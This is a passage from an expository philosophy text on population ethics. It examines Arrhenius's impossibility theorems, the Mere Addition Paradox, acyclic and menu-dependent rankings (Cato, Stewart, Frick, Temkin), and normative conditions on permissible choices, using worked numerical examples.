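Arrhenius could keep the weaker conditions by assuming a stronger form of acyclicity that Kowalczyk describes, known as Suzumura consistency. Under this principle, if a chain of "at least as good as" leads from X to Z, then Z is not better than X. One strict judgement is then enough in both the three-population case and the 1999 proof. But the principle is much closer to transitivity, and implies it if all populations are comparable. It also excludes Temkin's example, in which Sacrifice is as good as Gain, Gain is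 better than Start, and Start is better than Sacrifice. So if Arrhenius assumes less about the structure of the ranking, he tends to need stronger assumptions about which populations are better.

### A weaker Dominance Addition?

In a note, Arrhenius suggests weakening Dominance Addition. Applied to the example, the new condition implies that if A′∪B is worse than another population X in a given situation, then A is also worse than X in that situation. It does not require A′∪B to be better than A. Arrhenius says that one could prove an impossibility theorem from conditions like this, but does not pursue the idea.

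By Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, A′∪B is worse than C, so by the new condition, with C as X, A is worse than C. But by Quality, A is better than C. This contradiction does not require Maximality.

That does not improve on the theorem, because the new condition takes the place of transitivity. If "better than" is transitive, the condition follows from Dominance Addition, since anything better than A′∪B must be better than A. Without transitivity it does not follow, so it is not really weaker. The original cycle satisfies Dominance Addition but violates the new condition, because C is better than A′∪B but not better than A. Temkin also has a clear reason to reject the new condition. One of the main objections to A′∪B, when C is the alternative, is that it is unequal, and this objection does not apply to A.

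### Cato's acyclic ranking

In *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, the economist Susumu Cato (2024) strengthens a result of Stewart's about choices and presents a ranking, Theory α, that might seem to be a counterexample to the theorem. Theory α is acyclic and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and a weak addition principle, on which mere addition never makes a population worse.

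In Theory α, X is better than Y in only two cases:

- X and Y are the same size, and X has more total welfare.
- X is smaller than Y and has higher average welfare, and Y is not an extension of X, meaning that Y does not consist of X plus some extra lives.

There are no cycles, because one population can be better than another only if the other is at least as large. Size therefore never decreases from one population to the next in a cycle, and since the cycle ends where it began, all the populations must be the same size. But then each would need more total welfare than the next, and the last more than the first, which is impossible.

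In the running example, Theory α ranks C above A′∪B because they are the same size and C has the higher total, 20,200 versus 19,100. It ranks A above C because A is smaller and has a higher average, 90 versus 2, and C is not an extension of A. But it also ranks A above A′∪B, because A is smaller and has a higher average, and A′∪B is not an extension of A, since nobody in A′∪B has a welfare of 90. So Theory α violates Dominance Addition and is not a counterexample. It never ranks a larger population above a smaller one, so it violates Dominance Addition whenever anyone is added.

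Theory α also shows how strange it can be to keep the weak addition principle without Dominance Addition, because making the original people better off can turn an acceptable addition into a bad one. A∪B has 100 people at 90 and 10,000 at 1. It extends A, so it is not worse than A. If the 100 people are raised from 90 to 91, the result is A′∪B, which under Theory α is better than A∪B but worse than A.

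Another odd result is that A's one extra person is enough to keep it from being better than 99 people at 2. Theory α does satisfy Quality, which requires only one suitable excellent population, such as a single person at 90.

Cato mentions versions that compare the worst-off or the best-off people instead of the averages. Theory α implies that, if one person already lives at 97, it is better to add someone at −1 than three people at 1, because the averages are 48 and 25. The worst-off version has the clear advantage of avoiding such results, and Cato concludes that acyclic population ethics can also overcome an impossibility result that Arrhenius published in 2000. But that result is a different theorem from the one discussed here. Neither version ever ranks a larger population above a smaller one, so both reject Dominance Addition too.

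### What Temkin can still answer

Temkin could treat Maximality as one more plausible belief that conflicts with others. Arrhenius defends it by pointing out that, without it, one could always have picked a better population. But someone who accepts the cycle already accepts this about A, A′∪B and C, so they need a further reason to think such a cycle is impossible. Arrhenius's best reason is that a consequentialist facing a top-cycle has no right action available, but this will not persuade someone who accepts moral dilemmas or rejects consequentialism.

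Drawing on the Essentially Comparative View, Temkin can also answer that the three judgements are about pairs, and that different factors matter when all three populations are available. A weak population axiology could keep the original judgement about each pair but rank A first, C second and A′∪B last in the set of three. No set would then have a top-cycle. Arrhenius's conditions exclude this ranking because they apply in every set, but Temkin could accept them only for sets of two.

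Stewart discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Johann Frick, who ranks the mixed population last when all three are available because he thinks its inequality becomes unjust once there is an alternative without it. Stewart objects that if rankings can vary without restriction depending on the available options, they can fit any pattern of choices. For example, a theory could rank all populations as equally good whenever more than two are available, which would satisfy Maximality but be useless as a theory of value.

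Cato suggests requiring that if X is at least as good as Y in a larger set, it is also at least as good in any smaller set that contains both. If any two populations can be ranked against each other, as Cato assumes, this restriction brings the contradiction back. Suppose A′∪B is better than A when only those two are available. Then A cannot be at least as good as A′∪B when C is added, so A′∪B must still be better. The other two judgements carry over in the same way, and the three populations again form a top-cycle. Temkin would have to reject Cato's restriction, and the Essentially Comparative View gives him a reason to, because adding C can make the inequality in A′∪B newly relevant. He would still need to say which changes of this kind are allowed.

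Arrhenius does not discuss this answer. He responds to Temkin's worries about what nontransitivity would do to consequentialism and practical reason, but not to the Essentially Comparative View. He comes closest when he suggests that if "better" means something like "what one ought to prefer", it may depend on the alternatives and fail to be transitive, which might explain why some philosophers are willing to give up transitivity.

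## Arrhenius's theorem about right and wrong choices

A moral theory can take welfare into account in its rules about which choices are right or wrong, without ranking outcomes. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, holds that people should not add to the population at the expense of those who would exist anyway, and that parents who can choose which child to have should have the happier one. A paradox about which populations are better does not show that such rules conflict.

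David Boonin calls the paradox about value the Goodness Paradox and its counterpart about choices the Oughtness Paradox, and thinks that only the second has a satisfying solution. The solution relies on the consistent verdicts already mentioned: one ought to choose C if the only alternative is A′∪B, and A if the only alternative is C or if all three are available. Many people would add that A′∪B is permissible if the only alternative is A.

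### Parfit's objection and Kavka's principle

Parfit replied to Boonin in 1996 that consistency is not enough. To remove the force of the paradox about value, one has to defend the claim that choosing C would be morally worse than choosing A. The most straightforward defence is that C is a worse outcome, but the argument through A′∪B seems to show that C cannot be worse than A. So no one can use this defence without first solving the paradox about value.

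*Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* gives two answers to this. The first is to define "A is better than C" as "one ought to choose A when A and C are the only options". Claims about what is better then concern only pairs, and there is no reason to expect them to be transitive. But this does not give Parfit the justification he asks for, since "A is better than C" would merely restate that one ought to choose A. Arrhenius's second answer, which is more convincing, is to appeal directly to the facts that everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in C has a life barely worth living. These facts can decide the choice between A and C without deciding every choice with further options.

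Boonin's solution also requires that no principle like transitivity links choices between two options to choices among three. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed one in 1982: if it is permissible to choose X when the only alternative is Y, and permissible to choose Y when the only alternative is Z, then it is permissible to choose X when all three are available. C is permissible when the only alternative is A′∪B, and A′∪B is permissible when the only alternative is A. Kavka's principle then implies that C is permissible when all three are available, which contradicts the verdict that one ought to choose A in that case.

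Arrhenius rejects Kavka's principle because of a case of Parfit's. A woman can have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and on certain assumptions either choice is permissible. She may also choose to have no child when the alternative is to have the same child without the disability. The principle then implies that, with all three options available, she may have the child with the disability. But that seems wrong, because she could have had the same child without it.

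### Conditions that hold whatever else is available

The case shows that whether a choice is permissible can depend on the menu, the set of available options. Arrhenius agrees, but he thinks some relations between two options hold on every menu that contains both. For instance, if the woman can have the same child without the disability, having the child with the disability is wrong, whatever her other options are. Arrhenius builds this into his conditions, adapting a suggestion by the economist Amartya Sen. Some conditions have the form "if X and Y are both available, choosing Y is wrong". Others have the weaker form "if X and Y are both available and choosing X is wrong, then choosing Y is wrong too".

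Arrhenius illustrates the weaker form with two neighbours, George and Tony, who need help in the garden equally badly. If it would be wrong to help Tony next Sunday, perhaps because one has promised to help an elderly aunt, it would also be wrong to help George. John Broome pointed out that if one could also help Howard, who can see George's garden but not Tony's and would feel neglected if George got help, then it might be wrong to help George but right to help Tony. Arrhenius answers that the description of each outcome must include the effects on everyone's welfare, including Howard's.

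The theorem uses four conditions, all with the qualification "other things being equal":

- Normative Egalitarian Dominance: if a perfectly equal population is available, it is wrong to choose one of the same size in which everyone has lower welfare.
- Normative Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: if it is wrong to choose a perfectly equal population, it is also wrong to choose an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
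- Normative Dominance Addition: if it is wrong to choose the result of making everyone in a population better off and adding any number of lives worth living, it is also wrong to choose the original population.
- Normative Quality: there is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare such that, if it is wrong to choose it, it is also wrong to choose any population with very low positive welfare.

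Arrhenius proves that no moral theory can satisfy all four conditions and also Separate Satisfiability, which requires that the agent always have an action that is not wrong. Suppose the only options are A, A′∪B, C and a fourth population, D, with 10,100 people at welfare level 3.

| Choice | Why it is wrong | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| C: 10,100 people at 2 | D is available, and everyone there has 3 | Normative Egalitarian Dominance |
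| A′∪B: 100 people at 91 and 10,000 at 1 | Choosing C is wrong, and C is perfectly equal with a higher average | Normative Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |
| A: 100 people at 90 | Choosing A′∪B is wrong, and A′∪B improves on A's lives and adds lives worth living | Normative Dominance Addition |
| D: 10,100 people at 3 | Choosing A is wrong, and D's lives are barely worth living | Normative Quality |

Every option is wrong, which contradicts Separate Satisfiability.

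The proof needs D because the last three conditions only imply that one option is wrong if another is. With just A, A′∪B and C, a theory could satisfy all the conditions by permitting all three. Adding D makes C wrong, and the last three conditions then imply that the other options, including D, are wrong too.

The proof also needs no principle of transitivity, because conditionals about a single situation chain by ordinary logic. If A′∪B is wrong whenever C is, and A is wrong whenever A′∪B is, then A is wrong whenever C is. So the proof needs only one unconditional judgement, while the theorem about value needs three strict comparisons. But the conditionals are more demanding than judgements about pairs, because someone can think that A′∪B is the right choice when A is the only alternative and still deny that A is wrong whenever A′∪B is.

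One might object to the first step that choosing D over C is praiseworthy but not required. Arrhenius replies that acts beyond the call of duty typically involve a sacrifice, and choosing D requires none from the agent. The theorem also needs the condition only where the worse-off population has very low welfare, as C does. Another worry is that one of the options may be to do nothing, and people sometimes judge omissions more leniently. Arrhenius suggests applying the conditions only to active choices and supposing that doing nothing would be terrible and therefore forbidden.

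### Can C make A′∪B wrong without making A wrong?

Boonin's verdicts already conflict with Normative Dominance Addition, because they imply that when A, A′∪B and C are all available, choosing A′∪B is wrong and choosing A is not. The explanation is similar to the one Temkin gives about value. The 10,000 people at 1 would be better off in C, which counts against choosing A′∪B but not against choosing A.

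In a note, Arrhenius concedes that Parfit's case of the child yields a counterexample of this kind. Suppose the parents would each have welfare 50 without a child and 51 with one, and the child would have 40 with the disability and 60 without it. If all three options are available, it is wrong to have the child with the disability. That option makes the parents better off than they would be without a child and adds a life worth living, so Normative Dominance Addition implies that having no child is wrong too. Few people would accept this. The child with the disability could complain about the parents' choice, but if they have no child, nobody has that complaint. This explanation seems more general than the reply a defender might give, that other things are not equal here because people have a special freedom to decide whether to become parents.

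Johann Frick defends this pattern for the Mere Addition Paradox itself, using a mixed population in which the original people are no better off. As Stewart describes Frick's view, the small, excellent population and the mixed one are both permissible when they are the only options, but only the excellent one is permissible when the large, equal one is also available. Someone who chooses this way might seem open to exploitation if the options are offered one after another. Frick answers that an agent who knows that all three will be offered should treat them as available from the start. But then, Stewart notes, it is already wrong to choose the mixed population over the excellent one. So in a sequence of offers, Frick's pattern appears only when the agent does not know which options will follow.

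### The stronger theorem

Arrhenius grants that Normative Dominance Addition is questionable and proposes replacing it with two conditions, which he states only roughly. Normative Weak Non-Sadism is the condition that there is some number of horrible lives that it is wrong to add if one could instead add people with lives worth living. Normative Non-Extreme Priority is the condition that there is some very large benefit such that it is wrong to give one person a very small benefit instead of giving the large one to a vast number of people. He says that one can prove an impossibility theorem from these two conditions together with Normative Egalitarian Dominance, a version of Quality, and an egalitarian condition weaker than Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. He refers readers to his thesis, his 2011 paper and the unpublished book for the details.

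The thesis has two theorems about choices. One still uses a form of Dominance Addition. The other avoids it but uses Normative Non-Sadism in full. Under this condition, if it is wrong to add any number of lives worth living, it is also wrong to add any number of lives with negative welfare, even one that is only slightly bad. Arrhenius's proof uses five options. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that 100 excellent lives and 20,000 poor ones are enough for the conditions to apply.

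| Choice | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20,200 people at 2 | The same number of people could have 3 |
| 200 people at 90 and 20,000 at 1 | The previous choice is wrong, and it shares welfare equally and gives the 20,000 worst-off people more |
| 200 people at 90 and one at −1 | The previous choice is wrong, and it adds lives worth living to the 200 instead of a bad one |
| 100 people at 90 and 101 at 3 | The previous choice is wrong, and it gives 100 people 90 instead of 3, at the cost of one person having −1 instead of 3 |
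| 20,200 people at 3 | The previous choice is wrong, and it adds 100 excellent lives to 101 people at 3 instead of 20,099 more lives at 3 |

The third row is open to the same kind of objection as Normative Dominance Addition. The second choice may be wrong because 20,000 people could have been better off, and the third choice does not involve those people. One might find a single slightly bad life acceptable for the sake of 200 excellent ones. Weak Non-Sadism is more secure because it concerns horrible lives. It is hard to think of a further option that would make it acceptable to create horrible lives instead of good ones.

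But in both the thesis and the 2011 paper, Arrhenius proves the theorem with Weak Non-Sadism only for value, using transitivity, and not for choices. In the thesis he says that a version for choices can be made similarly, and in the 2011 paper he refers to other work for it. The conversion looks straightforward. One would replace each "at least as good as" with a conditional about wrongness and put every population in the proof on one menu, which is possible because there are finitely many. It is less clear whether all the resulting conditionals are plausible. Someone who thinks that creating a life not worth living wrongs the person who lives it could reject Non-Extreme Priority in cases where the small benefit makes a life worth living.

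Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, objects that Arrhenius's strongest theorem about value assumes that a finite number of small steps can lead from any welfare level to any other. Carlson extends the objection to all the theorems about value in Arrhenius's book manuscript, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has made the same objection. The assumption fails on some theories of welfare. Suppose each life has two whole-number scores, one for things like deep friendship and one for comfort, and that comfort matters only when two lives tie on friendship. Lives at (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and so on without end are all better than a life at (1, 1) but worse than a life at (2, 1), so no number of small gains in comfort will make the first life as good as the second.

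Arrhenius doubts that differences in welfare can be endlessly fine, so he thinks that probably only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two. Carlson replies that this reasoning shows at most that each level has a next one above it. That is also true in the example with two scores, where the next life above (1, 1) is (1, 2).

The theorem about A, A′∪B, C and D does not assume small steps, since it would hold even if 1, 2, 3, 90 and 91 were the only welfare levels. But it compares averages, and a theory with two scores is a problem for that step too. Suppose excellent lives score 1 for friendship and poor lives score 0. However many people B contains, the 100 people in A′ keep the average friendship score of A′∪B above 0. C then has a lower average friendship score than A′∪B, so Normative Non-Anti-Egalitarianism does not apply.

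### Stewart's theorem and Cato's

Stewart proves another theorem about choices, whose moral conditions apply only when there are two options. His Mere Addition condition permits choosing a population with extra lives worth living when the alternative is the same population without them. His version of Non-Anti-Egalitarianism forbids choosing an unequal population when the alternative is a perfectly equal one of the same size with higher total welfare. From these he derives a version of the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, there is some population of lives barely worth living that it is permissible to choose instead.

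To connect choices between two options with larger choices, he assumes Path Independence. One can split a menu into parts, find the permissible options in each part and then choose among those, without changing the final result. Temkin's car buyer, who compares two cars at a time, relies on something similar. Stewart defends the principle on the grounds that the order in which one considers the options is morally arbitrary, and that someone who violates it is open to manipulation by whoever controls the order. It is equivalent to two simpler principles together:

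- Property α: a permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed.
- Aizerman's Axiom: removing options that are not permissible does not make another such option permissible.

The proof is by contradiction. The options are A, A∪B (100 people at 90 and 10,000 at 1) and C, and the assumption is that C is not permissible when A is the only alternative. C is then not permissible when all three are available, because if it were, it would also be permissible against A alone, by Property α. A∪B is not permissible either, because if it were, it would also be permissible against C alone, contrary to Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. So if at least one option is permissible, it must be A. By Aizerman's Axiom, removing C does not make A∪B permissible, which contradicts Mere Addition. C must therefore be permissible when A is the only alternative.

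Parfit's case of the child does not count against Path Independence. The option that makes it wrong to have the child with the disability is itself permissible, and Aizerman's Axiom concerns only the removal of impermissible options. In Frick's pattern, C makes A∪B wrong even though C is also wrong, so the order of comparison matters. If we first reject C in favour of A and then compare A with A∪B, A and A∪B are both permissible, but if we consider all three together, only A is. Stewart points out that Boonin's solution depends on the order in the same way.

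For those who side with Frick, Stewart considers keeping Property α and weakening Aizerman's Axiom. The weaker principle is that if an option is the only permissible choice from one menu and a permissible choice from another, it is permissible when the two menus are combined. Frick's choices satisfy this, as do choices based on an acyclic ranking such as Cato's Theory α. But the rankings behind such choices need not be transitive, so Stewart expects defenders of transitivity to resist.

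Cato proves that the paradox follows from assumptions even weaker than Path Independence. His first axiom says that if an option is permissible on a menu of three, and also in a pairwise choice against one of the other two, it is permissible in a pairwise choice against the third. His second says that if two options are permissible on a menu, neither can become the only permissible option when the menu grows. Together these imply a form of transitivity: if X is the only permissible choice against Y, and Y is the only permissible choice against Z, then X is the only permissible choice against Z.

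C is the only permissible choice between C and A∪B. If A were the only permissible choice between A and C, it would also be the only permissible choice between A and A∪B, which contradicts Mere Addition. Frick can avoid this result by rejecting Cato's second axiom, since he permits both A and A∪B when they are the only options, but only A when C is also available.
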